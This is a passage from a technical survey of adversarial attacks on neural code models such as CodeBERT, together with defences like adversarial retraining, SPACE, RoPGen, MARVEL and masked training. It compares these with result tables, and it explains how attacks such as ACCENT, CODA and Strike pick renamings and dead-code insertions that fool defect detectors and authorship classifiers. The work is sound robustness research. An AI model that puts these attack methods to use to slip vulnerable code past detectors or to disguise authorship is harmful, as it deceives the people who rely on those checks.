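| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 94.34 | 90.32 | 93.22 | 91.23 | 91.04 | 90.89 | 92.33 | 91.42 | 92.58 |

ALERT's renamings are easy to defend against, even for models retrained only on dead-code examples, perhaps because its natural-looking examples are closer to ordinary code and need less correction. CARROT's and GraphCodeAttack's examples are much harder to defend against in authorship attribution and defect detection. The GraphCodeAttack paper suggests that CARROT's names are more disruptive because they don't have to look natural, and that GraphCodeAttack's insertions vary because a language model writes them.

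The limits of training on renaming as a defence against dead code are clearest in authorship attribution. GraphCodeBERT classified 41.44% of GraphCodeAttack's examples correctly after training on inserted patterns, but under 3% after training on either kind of renaming. The test set has only 132 files, so one file can move a score by a percentage point or more, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. Overall, GraphCodeAttack's evaluation showed no significant difference in this task between training on ALERT's examples and training on its own (p = 0.893), and both did better than training on CARROT's.

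In defect detection, the choice of training data made almost no difference against dead code. All six scores lie between 57.80% and 60.47%, while random guessing would score about 50%. Replaying old adversarial examples also makes any retraining look more effective than it is, because the test inputs all worked against the old weights and some may stop working after any change to them. GraphCodeAttack's table doesn't include a model retrained on ordinary code, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from the adversarial examples.

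Tian and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 15 models. They split each test set in half, attacked one half to make training examples, and kept the other half for testing. Besides the three tasks above, they used functionality classification, where the model sorts C programs into 104 types, and defect prediction on CodeChef, where it also names the type of defect. CodeT5 is a pretrained model that can also generate text. The table shows the percentage of previously successful attacks that failed after retraining.

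| Task and model | CARROT → CARROT | ALERT → CARROT | CODA → CARROT | CARROT → ALERT | ALERT → ALERT | CODA → ALERT | CARROT → CODA | ALERT → CODA | CODA → CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects (Devign), CodeBERT | 29.14 | 21.11 | 29.69 | 23.43 | 26.27 | 34.44 | 32.16 | 31.73 | 38.82 |
| Defects (Devign), GraphCodeBERT | 12.37 | 19.59 | 21.65 | 16.33 | 17.35 | 23.71 | 25.77 | 24.74 | 34.02 |
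| Defects (Devign), CodeT5 | 52.03 | 39.76 | 82.03 | 42.26 | 49.11 | 44.26 | 41.43 | 45.52 | 52.54 |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 83.15 | 42.31 | 94.44 | 52.65 | 72.46 | 75.32 | 38.51 | 71.45 | 89.78 |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 75.00 | 66.67 | 77.50 | 79.17 | 84.29 | 92.31 | 35.71 | 57.69 | 92.97 |
| Clones, CodeT5 | 67.77 | 57.63 | 75.85 | 69.94 | 64.36 | 81.63 | 42.15 | 51.74 | 79.88 |
| Authorship, CodeBERT | 45.06 | 40.67 | 41.03 | 51.25 | 56.25 | 58.82 | 45.67 | 43.33 | 76.47 |
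| Authorship, GraphCodeBERT | 81.75 | 67.08 | 72.40 | 79.41 | 78.67 | 100.00 | 45.59 | 80.39 | 84.75 |
| Authorship, CodeT5 | 70.95 | 65.91 | 73.48 | 55.73 | 71.88 | 76.44 | 44.31 | 52.56 | 72.37 |
| Functionality, CodeBERT | 83.46 | 72.80 | 81.51 | 70.83 | 71.75 | 79.41 | 78.92 | 71.18 | 95.43 |
| Functionality, GraphCodeBERT | 67.53 | 75.19 | 77.27 | 32.04 | 52.62 | 62.98 | 91.22 | 90.81 | 93.08 |
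| Functionality, CodeT5 | 25.31 | 21.33 | 27.36 | 41.07 | 57.14 | 57.42 | 24.87 | 59.58 | 63.76 |
| Defects (CodeChef), CodeBERT | 52.73 | 25.81 | 66.03 | 74.88 | 75.87 | 83.12 | 76.86 | 68.66 | 85.36 |
| Defects (CodeChef), GraphCodeBERT | 68.20 | 48.54 | 74.88 | 52.73 | 63.91 | 59.45 | 67.08 | 68.66 | 76.14 |
| Defects (CodeChef), CodeT5 | 31.48 | 34.08 | 37.73 | 31.75 | 42.22 | 55.77 | 54.45 | 54.18 | 73.83 |
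| Average, rounded | 56 | 47 | 62 | 52 | 59 | 66 | 50 | 58 | 74 |

CODA's examples were the best training data on average, even against the other two attacks, CARROT and ALERT. Training on a mix of renaming and restructuring apparently helps the model more than training on renaming alone. But on average, more than a third of CARROT's and ALERT's old examples still fooled the models trained on CODA's examples.

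The column for CODA's examples is a weaker test of new kinds of change than it seems, because most of CODA's success comes from renaming. Against CodeBERT, CODA succeeded on 73.04% of programs across the five tasks. This fell to 62.73% without restructuring and to 35.14% without renaming. A model trained on ALERT's renamings can therefore do reasonably well against CODA without handling changes in structure.

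Clean accuracy hardly changed, averaging 86.75% before retraining with CODA and 86.91% after. Tian and colleagues measured it on the whole test set, but the retraining data included altered copies of half of that set, so the second figure may be slightly too high.

The two studies got very different results for ALERT. On Devign, CodeBERT retrained on ALERT's examples got 88.11% of ALERT's old examples right in GraphCodeAttack's test, but only 26.27% in the test by Tian and colleagues. A likely reason is the amount of training data. GraphCodeAttack's developers used the hardened model that ALERT's developers had published, while Tian and colleagues made their extra examples from half of the test set, at most 1,366 functions.

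Recent tests of retraining still reuse old adversarial examples. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Strike, which asks a language model to insert harmless-looking lines, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder independent statements, and then renames identifiers. Strike fooled models on 98.54% of the defect-detection programs they had classified correctly, compared with 93.32% for CODA. Duan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on Strike's examples improves results across attacks without hurting clean accuracy, but they tested this on fixed sets of altered programs. Strike also makes the third step of the recipe riskier, because the old label may be wrong if a rewrite changes what the program does. Duan and colleagues don't claim that every rewritten program behaves like the original, and they ran programs to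 check this only for part of the defect-detection data.

*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) covers code search, where a model ranks code snippets against a query and the attacker alters a snippet to make it match better. The paper fine-tunes a search model with altered snippets as examples of wrong matches. Two sets of attacks then failed, one computed on the original pretrained model and one transferred from OASIS, a separate code search system. The paper calls both attacks static, so the result is evidence that old attacks stop working, but it doesn't show what a new search for attacks would find.

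### Attacks run again on the retrained model

Zhang and colleagues ran RNNS and MHM against three CodeBERT models that ALERT's developers had hardened with their own examples. In a separate experiment, they retrained CodeBERT on RNNS examples with a contrastive method. Contrastive training usually pulls the vectors of a program and its altered copy together and pushes those of unrelated programs apart, but Zhang and colleagues give no details of their method. The table shows attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender. In the Java250 task, the model identifies which programming problem a Java program solves.

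| Task | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuned on ALERT's examples | Contrastive training on RNNS examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | RNNS | 69.18 | 95.37 | 40.46 |
| Defects | MHM | 50.51 | 92.23 | 23.69 |
| Defects | ALERT | 52.29 | – | 24.53 |
| Authorship | RNNS | 73.39 | 51.88 | 19.81 |
| Authorship | MHM | 64.70 | 43.26 | 23.58 |
| Authorship | ALERT | 34.98 | – | 14.28 |
| Clones | RNNS | 46.50 | 12.90 | – |
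| Clones | MHM | 39.66 | 28.17 | – |
| Java250 | RNNS | 75.12 | – | 19.67 |
| Java250 | MHM | 74.03 | – | 6.65 |
| Java250 | ALERT | 50.50 | – | 42.91 |

Fine-tuning on ALERT's examples helped in clone detection and authorship attribution. In defect detection, the fine-tuned model was easier to fool than the undefended one, and RNNS needed 282 queries per program instead of 588. This is apparently the same published model that answered 88.11% of ALERT's examples correctly in GraphCodeAttack's test. All three attacks only rename identifiers, so the model had already seen the kind of change that fooled it. Zhang and colleagues do not comment on the increased vulnerability.

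The contrastive results are much better. Success rates fell for every attack Zhang and colleagues tried, and clean accuracy on defect detection rose slightly, from 63.76% to 65.14%. Protection still varied with the search method. On Java250, MHM's success rate dropped from 74.03% to 6.65%, but ALERT's dropped only from 50.50% to 42.91%. The two hardened models differ in both their examples and their training method, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of better examples and contrastive training.

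*XOXO* provides the most direct test of ordinary adversarial retraining. It introduces a renaming attack called GCGS, which first tries single renamings and measures how much each one lowers the model's confidence, then combines the most damaging ones. The paper retrains three models on GCGS examples from Devign and then runs GCGS again.

| Model | Success rate before | Queries before | Success rate after | Queries after |
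|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.18% | 259 | 99.35% | 57 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.11% | 229 | 99.93% | 30 |
| CodeT5+ (110 million parameters) | 97.76% | 177 | 87.42% | 444 |

This test favoured the defender, since the attack and the kind of change were the same as in training. Only CodeT5+ became harder to attack, and the attack still succeeded on seven out of eight programs. *XOXO* warns that the apparent increase in attack success for the other two models may be experimental noise, since success rates also varied between runs before retraining. Even so, these results and those of Zhang and colleagues make it hard to rely on ordinary adversarial fine-tuning for defect detection with CodeBERT.

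The task may be part of the problem. In this study, CodeBERT is right on only about 62% of Devign functions, while always answering "not vulnerable" would be right on roughly 54%. A model that is barely better than a fixed answer probably has little solid evidence for its correct predictions, so an attacker can change them with small edits to the code.

### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

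Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested generalisation to other kinds of change more systematically. They wrote ten edits that don't affect whether a function is vulnerable, such as renaming the parameters or the function, reordering the parameters, adding unexecuted code, comments or white space, and moving the function's body into a new function. An eleventh option applies one of the ten at random to each function.

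For every edit, they compared altering only the test programs, altering the training and test programs in the same way, and altering the training programs with one edit and the test programs with another. They tested six pretrained models on Devign and on VulDeePecker, a dataset of C and C++ fragments. The table gives clean scores in per cent (accuracy for Devign, F1 for VulDeePecker), followed by the average change in percentage points.

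| Model | Devign, clean | Test only | Same edit | Different edits | VulDeePecker, clean | Test only | Same edit | Different edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3 | −4.3 | −1.1 | −5.0 | 88.0 | −2.8 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| CoTexT | 67.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 | −3.0 | 87.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 | 86.9 | −9.3 | −0.6 | −9.1 |
| CodeBERT | 65.1 | −3.4 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 87.3 | −4.5 | −0.7 | −8.2 |
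| VulBERTa | 63.9 | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.5 | 87.3 | −8.2 | −0.9 | −7.3 |
| PLBart | 63.3 | −2.1 | −0.7 | −2.6 | 86.5 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −3.5 |

Training on the edit used in testing recovered about two thirds of the lost score. Training on a different edit recovered none of it on average and usually lowered the score further. On Devign, all six models did worse on edited test programs after training on a different edit than after training on ordinary code. Risse and Böhme conclude that the models learn to ignore only the edit they were trained on.

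The drops look small next to the attack success rates above because the experiment did not search for the most harmful version of each edit. Renaming lowered the models' scores on Devign by about one point or less, although RNNS can use renaming to overturn most of CodeBERT's correct answers there. The experiment therefore measures how well training on one kind of change carries over to others, but gives little evidence of how a retrained model would perform against an attacker who uses the model to choose edits.

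Risse and Böhme also departed from the usual training setup by altering every training program and keeping no originals, so a model could come to expect, for example, that every function has an extra comment. Some of the additional loss may come from this, and keeping the originals might reduce it.

Training on a variety of edits worked better. When Risse and Böhme gave each training function a random edit and held one edit back for testing, the models recovered part of the lost performance on the held-out edit, but still did worse than models trained on that exact edit. Several of the ten edits are similar, such as the different ways of adding comments, so training on an edit like the held-out one may have helped. The benefit of variety fits the advantage of CODA's mixed examples in the test by Tian and colleagues, and suggests that developers who retrain should cover as many kinds of change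 as possible.

Retraining of this kind can make a model's predictions more stable without improving what those predictions are based on. Risse and Böhme paired vulnerable functions from Devign with their repaired versions and tested whether models trained on the standard data could tell them apart. The six models averaged 43.4% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, and training on such pairs raised this only to 59.8%. They also checked 100 functions that Devign labels as vulnerable. They found a real vulnerability in 68, found none in 23, and could not decide on the other nine. A developer who reuses Devign's labels for altered programs therefore carries over its labelling mistakes.

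## Retraining without an attack on each program: SPACE, RoPGen and MARVEL

SPACE, RoPGen and MARVEL are active defences that try to make retraining less compute-intensive or broader than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. SPACE and MARVEL perturb the embeddings of identifiers, the lists of numbers that represent names inside the model, without writing altered programs. RoPGen rewrites code, but mostly by fixed rules about coding style, so it doesn't have to search for an adversarial version of every program.

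### SPACE: the worst small shift of a name

CodeBERT splits code into sub-words, so `string_a` becomes `string`, `_` and `a`, and looks up a vector for each piece. A program of n sub-words becomes a matrix with n rows. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, add a second matrix δ of the same size and train the model on the sum:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖_F ≤ ε of L(f_θ(φ(X) + δ), y) ]

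X is a program, y is its correct answer, φ(X) is its embedding matrix, f_θ is the model with weights θ, L is the loss and E is the average over the training data. The Frobenius norm ‖δ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. The inner maximisation looks for the shift δ, with norm at most ε, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that shift. An attack on real code has to try names one at a time, because no name lies halfway between `array` and `items`. Embeddings can vary continuously, so the gradient directly gives the direction in which to shift them.

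Researchers had already trained models of ordinary text this way, but code raises two difficulties. A shift on a keyword could change what the code means and make the old label wrong. If each occurrence of a name gets its own shift, the result resembles a program in which one variable has several names. SPACE (Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Embeddings) therefore shifts only identifiers, and gives every occurrence of an identifier the same shift. For each batch of programs, training goes as follows:

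1. Set the shift δᵢ of every identifier i to zero.
2. Copy δᵢ to each place where identifier i occurs, leave all other sub-words alone, and run the model.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for the weights and add 1/K of it to a running total.
4. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss for each shift and move the shift uphill: δᵢ ← Π(δᵢ + η · gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖_F). The function Π shortens the shift if it has grown longer than ε.
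5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run K times, then update the weights once with the running total.

Suppose a name has the vector (1.00, 0.50), its gradient is (3, 4) and η is 0.1. The gradient has length 5, so the shift is (0.06, 0.08), and the vector becomes (1.06, 0.58) wherever the name occurs.

Li, Wu and Zhao set K to 3, so SPACE needs about three passes through the network per program, whereas ALERT makes about a thousand queries. The shift starts at zero, so the first pass is ordinary training on the clean program.

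### Shifted vectors and real names

A shifted vector almost never corresponds to a name that a programmer could write, because it falls between the vectors for the roughly 50,000 sub-words in CodeBERT's table. Li, Wu and Zhao therefore call their examples "virtual".

The shifts are also very small. In defect detection η is 0.0005, so if the code follows the printed algorithm, the model trains on shifts of length zero, then at most 0.0005, then at most 0.001. Two different names are probably much farther apart. A real renaming can also change the number of sub-words, as when `buf` becomes `output_buffer`, and a shift cannot add rows to the matrix.

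SPACE therefore makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the embeddings of names in the training data, rather than training it on renaming attacks. A real renaming can change an embedding much more, so only an experiment can show whether this training helps. Li, Wu and Zhao ran MHM and ALERT, two renaming attacks that were not used in training, against several versions of GraphCodeBERT. They call the dataset Defects4J, but their description of it matches Devign. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rates in per cent.

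| Training | Clean accuracy | MHM | ALERT, greedy search only | ALERT, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.06 | 55.17 | 71.89 | 76.95 |
| Rewritten copies of the programs | 63.47 | 56.24 | 69.91 | 75.91 |
| Random shifts, all sub-words | 64.41 | 54.89 | 70.69 | 74.75 |
| Worst shifts, all sub-words | 64.45 | 52.36 | 69.34 | 73.53 |
| Random shifts, identifiers only | 65.08 | 50.27 | 65.81 | 69.54 |
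| SPACE | 66.12 | 44.32 | 61.01 | 65.89 |

SPACE lowered every success rate by about 11 points and raised clean accuracy by two. On CodeBERT, accuracy rose from 62.08% to 66.01%. Random shifts on identifiers, with no adversary, gave roughly half of the robustness gain and did better than worst-case shifts applied to all sub-words. So limiting the shifts to identifiers matters at least as much as searching for the worst case. ALERT still fooled the SPACE model on about two thirds of the functions that the model had classified correctly.

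MHM and ALERT need a classifier's probabilities, so for code search and question answering Li, Wu and Zhao built a fixed test set instead. It combines three kinds of semantics-preserving change, including renaming, that had worked best in an earlier study. Code search is scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is highest when the right snippet comes first. The altered programs lowered CodeBERT's score by 5.5 points with ordinary training and 1.9 with SPACE, and GraphCodeBERT's by 6.6 and 2.1. The smaller drops with SPACE are some evidence that it protects against unseen changes, but the scores do not separate the effect of renaming from that of the other two edits, and Li, Wu and Zhao did not search for the most harmful version of each program. They ran each experiment once, with one random seed.

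### RoPGen: training on other people's style

Unlike SPACE, which trains on programs that nobody could write, RoPGen (Robust coding style Patterns Generation) produces real code. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed it for authorship attribution, where an attacker might want to pass off code as someone else's or avoid recognition.

Li, Chen and colleagues describe coding style with 23 attributes that a tool can change automatically in C, C++ or Java. These include naming conventions, the position of variable declarations, the choice between `for` and `while`, and the depth of nested statements. Their imitation attack extracts these attributes from the attacker's program and from several programs by the target author, then rewrites the attacker's program wherever the two styles differ. In their example, the target usually nests statements two deep and the attacker's program goes to three,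 so the tool splits `main` into two functions. It also renames temporary variables and changes the loops and library calls. The hiding attack compares the program with every other author's style and imitates the one that should mislead the model most.

Neither attack has to query the model, so rewriting a program takes about 1.5 seconds. An older attack, which uses Monte Carlo tree search to test sequences of edits on the model, takes 2,417 seconds per program.

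RoPGen turns the same rewriting rules into training data:

1. It rewrites training programs in the style of each of the other authors but keeps the true author as the label. With 204 authors, that means 203 copies of each program it treats this way.
2. It makes a second set of programs with smaller changes. If some adversarial examples are available, it takes the sequence of edits behind each one and applies it to every training program. Otherwise it changes one attribute at a time.
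3. It trains the whole network on the originals and the imitations, and at the same time trains several sub-networks on the second set. Each sub-network consists of the first part of every layer, for example the first 80% of its nodes, and shares its weights with the whole.

The loss is the sum of the two parts:

L_RoPGen = l(N(θ, u), v) + Σⱼ l(N(θ_wⱼ, u′), v′)

N is the network, u a program from the first set with author v, u′ a program from the second set with author v′, and θ_wⱼ the weights of sub-network j. The second term adds its own gradient to the ordinary one, a technique Li, Chen and colleagues call gradient augmentation. They want different parts of the network to learn different signs of authorship, so that an attacker has more to imitate.

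RoPGen was tested on the attribution models DL-CAIS, a recurrent network with a random forest on top, and PbNN, which uses code2vec. Across four datasets, it reduced the success rate of targeted attacks by 22.8 points on average and that of untargeted attacks by 41.0. The accuracy of DL-CAIS rose by 2.6 points on average, while that of PbNN fell by 6.5, mostly because of a drop from 84.8% to 67.6% on the Google Code Jam C++ files. A developer who depends on PbNN might reasonably decide that the added robustness isn't worth this loss of accuracy.

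The averages combine attacks that RoPGen trains on directly with one that is harder to cover. Li, Chen and colleagues also trained DL-CAIS with parts of the method and with tree-search examples alone. The table gives attack success rates on the C++ files, in per cent.

| Training | Tree search, chosen author | Tree search, any wrong author | Imitation | Hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2 | 87.7 | 43.9 | 94.8 |
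| Tree-search examples added | 20.4 | 61.4 | 45.7 | 100.0 |
| Imitated styles added | 25.7 | 80.6 | 3.2 | 15.8 |
| Imitated styles and smaller changes, no sub-networks | 21.3 | 62.7 | 3.8 | 15.4 |
| Full RoPGen | 19.4 | 58.3 | 3.4 | 15.0 |

Training on imitated styles nearly stopped the imitation attack but hardly affected tree search, although both attacks rewrite real code without changing what it does. Training on tree-search examples left the model just as vulnerable to imitation and slightly more vulnerable to hiding. RoPGen does well in all four columns largely because its training data include both kinds of example. The sub-networks, the most original part of the design, lowered the success rates by less than five points here.

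RoPGen also helps less against a stronger attacker. The tree search in the table could apply at most three edits. With five, it made DL-CAIS name a chosen author 38.8% of the time before RoPGen and 37.7% after. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) found that rewriting by GPT-4 also tended to fool newer models more often when it changed more lines. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) tested large language models against RoPGen's transformations and found that, without any retraining, the language models were more resistant than older attribution models.

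RoPGen reduces searching but takes much longer to train. Training PbNN on the C++ files took 5,876 seconds, up from 65.5, or about 90 times as long. Answering a query took about as long as before.

### MARVEL: two models that learn from each other

*Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents MARVEL, which trains two copies of the same model side by side. The clean copy receives ordinary programs, and the noisy copy receives the same programs with noise added to the embeddings of their identifiers. As in SPACE, the "adversarial" data are these noisy embeddings, not rewritten programs.

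The noise starts as a random Gaussian vector z, and MARVEL makes it larger for names that the network pays more attention to:

rᵢ = m · sᵢ / Σs + 1, δᵢ = rᵢ · z

Here sᵢ is the average attention that the network's layers give to identifier i, and m is the number of identifiers. For three identifiers with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the factors are 2.5, 1.75 and 1.75. Every occurrence of an identifier gets the same noise. MARVEL then pushes the noise in the harmful direction with gradient steps like those of SPACE.

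Each copy learns from the correct labels and from the other copy's probabilities:

L_noisy = (1 − α) · CE_noisy + α · KL(p_clean ‖ p_noisy)

L_clean = (1 − α) · CE_clean + α · KL(p_noisy ‖ p_clean)

CE is the ordinary classification loss, KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and α is 0.3. If there are two possible answers, and the clean copy gives the right one a probability of 0.9 while the noisy copy gives it 0.6, the noisy copy's classification loss is 0.51 and its KL term is 0.23. Its total loss is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 0.23, or about 0.43. The KL term moves the noisy copy's probabilities towards the clean copy's more accurate ones, while the matching term in the other loss moves the clean copy's towards probabilities that survive noise.

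MARVEL then freezes both copies, joins their final vectors and trains a new classifier on the result. It runs both copies on every query and still gives the noisy one random noise, but without the gradient steps. Unlike most active defences, it therefore needs more computation for each query. Training and answering each take about four times as long as with ordinary fine-tuning and use about twice the memory.

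Wang and colleagues ran ALERT, MHM and CODA against the defended models, so these are adaptive attacks. The defended models were not trained on examples from any of the three. The table gives the attacks' success rates against CodeBERT as percentages. Python800 is the Python counterpart of Java250.

| Task | ALERT, none | ALERT, SPACE | ALERT, MARVEL | MHM, none | MHM, SPACE | MHM, MARVEL | CODA, none | CODA, SPACE | CODA, MARVEL |
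|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | 37.96 | 37.84 | 9.17 | 68.52 | 70.27 | 12.04 | 84.91 | 84.40 | 13.08 |
| Defects (Devign) | 58.70 | 61.58 | 30.01 | 71.11 | 84.86 | 69.88 | 97.78 | 96.99 | 80.17 |
| Defects (CodeChef) | 73.34 | 75.50 | 38.13 | 47.99 | 68.97 | 45.38 | 68.24 | 61.94 | 54.35 |
| Java250 | 33.96 | 30.83 | 11.28 | 39.41 | 33.10 | 17.68 | 59.45 | 55.21 | 10.99 |
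| Python800 | 54.28 | 53.22 | 13.95 | 50.05 | 48.33 | 35.08 | 37.76 | 40.48 | 11.77 |

MARVEL roughly halved the average attack success rate on all three models that Wang and colleagues tried, from 58.90% to 30.20% on CodeBERT, from 63.65% to 34.24% on GraphCodeBERT and from 55.79% to 28.55% on UniXcoder. It helped least on Devign, where MHM did almost as well against the defended CodeBERT as before and CODA still fooled it four times out of five. MARVEL's average lead over CREAM, which tries to remove the misleading influence of names, was about 14 points across all 30 comparisons. Wang and colleagues report 15.33 points, but they average only the 28 comparisons that MARVEL won.

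SPACE did no better than ordinary training in this test. Averaged over the 15 combinations of task and attack, attacks on CodeBERT succeeded 60.23% of the time with SPACE and 58.90% without a defence. The 11-point gain on GraphCodeBERT in the original experiments shrank to between two and five points on Devign. Wang and colleagues concede that their extension of the rival methods to new models and datasets may contain mistakes, and Li, Wu and Zhao tuned the step size separately for each task. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for SPACE, which cut average attack success on defect detection from 42.43% to 27.29% after 2,240 seconds of training. RoPGen cut it further, to 21.77%, but took 141,010 seconds. Because these results differ so much, a developer should test SPACE on the actual task before relying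 on it.

Wang and colleagues state that MARVEL keeps accuracy within 2.43% of the original, in either direction, but the largest change in their results is a gain of 3.03 points, for GraphCodeBERT on authorship attribution. That gain amounts to four of the 132 test files. The largest loss is 1.47 points, for CodeBERT on Java250, so none of the reported losses exceeds the stated margin.

The protection may come from training, from the noise added during use, or from both. Attacks like ALERT follow small drops in the model's confidence, and random noise may hide those drops without improving the model's judgement. Wang and colleagues partly separated the two effects by testing each copy alone on authorship attribution. The clean copy receives no noise during use, so any robustness it gains must come from training alongside the noisy copy. For CodeBERT, CODA's success rate was 84.91% on the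 original model, 39.25% on the clean copy and 14.29% on the noisy one. The clean copy gained much less for GraphCodeBERT, where the rate was 92.86% on the original model, 80.37% on the clean copy and 32.98% on the noisy one. An attacker might recover some of the difference between the copies by averaging several answers to the same query, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Structural changes

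SPACE and MARVEL change only the rows of the matrix that belong to identifiers. Rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop changes other rows, and inserting dead code adds new ones. Neither method trains the model on such edits, so any protection against them would have to be indirect. Wang and colleagues argue that MARVEL's noise stops the model from classifying by names. A model that relies less on names may rely more on structure, which could make structural edits more damaging.

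MARVEL may have blocked most of CODA's renaming and little of its restructuring, but the tests above do not separate the two. MARVEL cut CODA's average success rate against CodeBERT from 69.63% to 34.07%, close to the 35.14% that Tian and colleagues measured for CODA without renaming against an undefended CodeBERT. The two sets of experiments share only some tasks, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

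RoPGen trains on structural changes, including changes to loops, conditional statements and how functions are split, but not on inserted dead code. Strike, the attack of Duan and colleagues, inserts dead code first, then tries its other structural edits, and changes names only if they all fail.

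## Masked training for code comment generation

Masked training hides some of the names in a program during training, whereas SPACE and MARVEL blur them. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for models that write code comments, along with ACCENT, the renaming attack they tested it against. For a Transformer (the type of network behind CodeBERT and most language models) that comments Java methods, ACCENT cuts the BLEU score from 44.58 to 13.23, and masked training brings it back up to 40.10. However, the test probably used old adversarial examples, and at least one other model recovered much less.

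### How ACCENT chooses new names

ACCENT needs only the comments that a model writes and a reference comment to score them against. It attacks a program p in four steps:

1. List the identifiers in p.
2. For each identifier w, find the five names closest in meaning. The vectors for this comparison come from word2vec, a small network that learns to predict the words around a given word, so that words with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. ACCENT leaves out names that p already contains, because a clash could stop the program from compiling.
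3. Put each of the five names into p in turn, let the model write a comment, and keep the name w* that lowers BLEU most:

   w* = argmax over w′ of [score(p) − score(p with w′ in place of w)]

4. Rank the identifiers and replace the top two or three wherever they occur.

The ranking combines two numbers:

H(w) = S(p, w) · Δscore(w)

Δscore(w) is the drop in BLEU from replacing the identifier w with w*. S(p, w) is the saliency of w, the cosine similarity between its vector and a vector for the whole program p, which Zhou and colleagues take from a separate network. Suppose renaming a loop counter lowers BLEU by 10 and the counter has a saliency of 0.3, while renaming the method lowers BLEU by 8 and its name has a saliency of 0.6. The products are 3 for the counter and 4.8 for the method name, so ACCENT replaces the method name first. If Δscore(w) or S(p, w) is zero, ACCENT ranks the identifier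 by the other, scaled down by a constant.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report in *Training Deep Code Comment Generation Models via Data Augmentation* that methods in the Java dataset contain 3.2 identifiers on average. ACCENT so needs only about 17 queries to attack an average method, one for the original and five for each identifier. With a limit of three replacements, it renames nearly every identifier in such a method.

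### The damage to five comment generators

Zhou and colleagues trained five models on about 70,000 Java methods and 50,000 Python functions, then attacked them. The LSTM (an older type of network for sequences) and the Transformer treat code as a sequence of words. The GNN also uses a graph of the program's structure. CSCG learns to write comments and code at the same time, and Rencos looks up similar code to help write the comment.

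The table gives BLEU scores with at most two identifiers renamed. "Random" means both the identifiers and their new names were chosen at random, and MHM is the sampling attack from the earlier retraining experiments.

| Model | Java, clean | Random | MHM | ACCENT | Python, clean | Random | MHM | ACCENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 35.47 | 24.34 | 20.54 | 13.08 | 30.83 | 23.62 | 18.41 | 18.30 |
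| Transformer | 44.58 | 27.38 | 15.73 | 13.23 | 33.15 | 25.76 | 19.41 | 18.87 |
| GNN | 39.41 | – | 16.89 | 16.44 | 31.24 | – | 20.49 | 19.38 |
| CSCG | 42.39 | 23.55 | 13.46 | 8.85 | 30.82 | 23.56 | 19.18 | 11.90 |
| Rencos | 44.00 | – | 40.99 | 40.68 | 33.34 | – | 30.97 | 31.02 |

ACCENT clearly outperformed MHM against the LSTM on Java and against CSCG. Its lead was small elsewhere, except against Rencos on Python, where MHM was slightly ahead. Allowing a third replacement hardly changed ACCENT's results. For example, the Transformer's score on Java fell only from 13.23 to 13.14, presumably because two replacements had already removed most of the useful names.

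Random renaming, which uses no information about the model, accounted for 17 of the 31 points the Transformer lost on Java. The comparison is rough because only about 31% of the randomly altered Java programs compiled, but it suggests that losing the right names greatly lowers the model's performance, whatever replaces them. Masked training targets that part of the problem.

Rencos lost only about 7% of its score in either language. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the similar code that it retrieves, which also suggests that many test methods closely resemble methods in the collection it searches. Renaming two variables leaves most of a method unchanged, so Rencos can still find the similar one and its comment.

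The "success rate" in these experiments is the percentage fall in BLEU multiplied by the share of altered programs that compile, which differs from the attack success rate used for classifiers. ACCENT's figure of 70.32% for the Transformer on Java therefore means that the average score fell by that much, not that seven comments in ten became wrong.

### Training on code with hidden names

For each program in a batch, masked training makes a copy p′ in which the symbol for an unknown word replaces k randomly chosen identifiers. The model writes a comment for the original and for the copy, and training compares both with the same reference comment. The loss for one program is the average surprise over the m words of the reference comment:

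L(p, com) = −(1/m) · Σₜ log P(comₜ | com₍<t₎, p)

Here comₜ is word number t of the comment, and P is the probability that the model gives it after the words before it. Training then looks for the weights θ that minimise a weighted sum:

θ* = argmin over θ of [λ · L_origin(p, com) + (1 − λ) · L_masked(p′, com)]

For example, the `avg_velocity` function divides `distance` by `time`, and its reference comment is "return the average velocity". If the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 when it sees the original code, the loss is about 0.48. If hiding the function's name and `distance` in a masked copy lowers only the last two probabilities, to 0.2 and 0.1, the loss on that copy is 1.06. With λ at 0.5, the total loss is about 0.77, and most of it comes from the masked copy.

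On the original program, the easiest way to lower the loss is to repeat the function's name in the comment. The masked copy hides that name, so the model has to use what is left, such as the division, the types and the name `time`. Identifiers are hidden at random, so the model can't rely on any particular one. The original programs stay in the loss to protect clean accuracy, and the model can still use a name when it has one. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary training, while setting it to 0 and hiding every variable would be much like the training without names that Yefet and colleagues tried on code2vec.

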